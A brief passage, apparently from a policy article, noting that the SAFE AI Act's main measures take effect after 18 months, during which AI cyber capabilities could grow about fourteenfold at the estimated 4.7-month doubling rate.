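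The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI's cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would grow about fourteenfold before the new standards applied.
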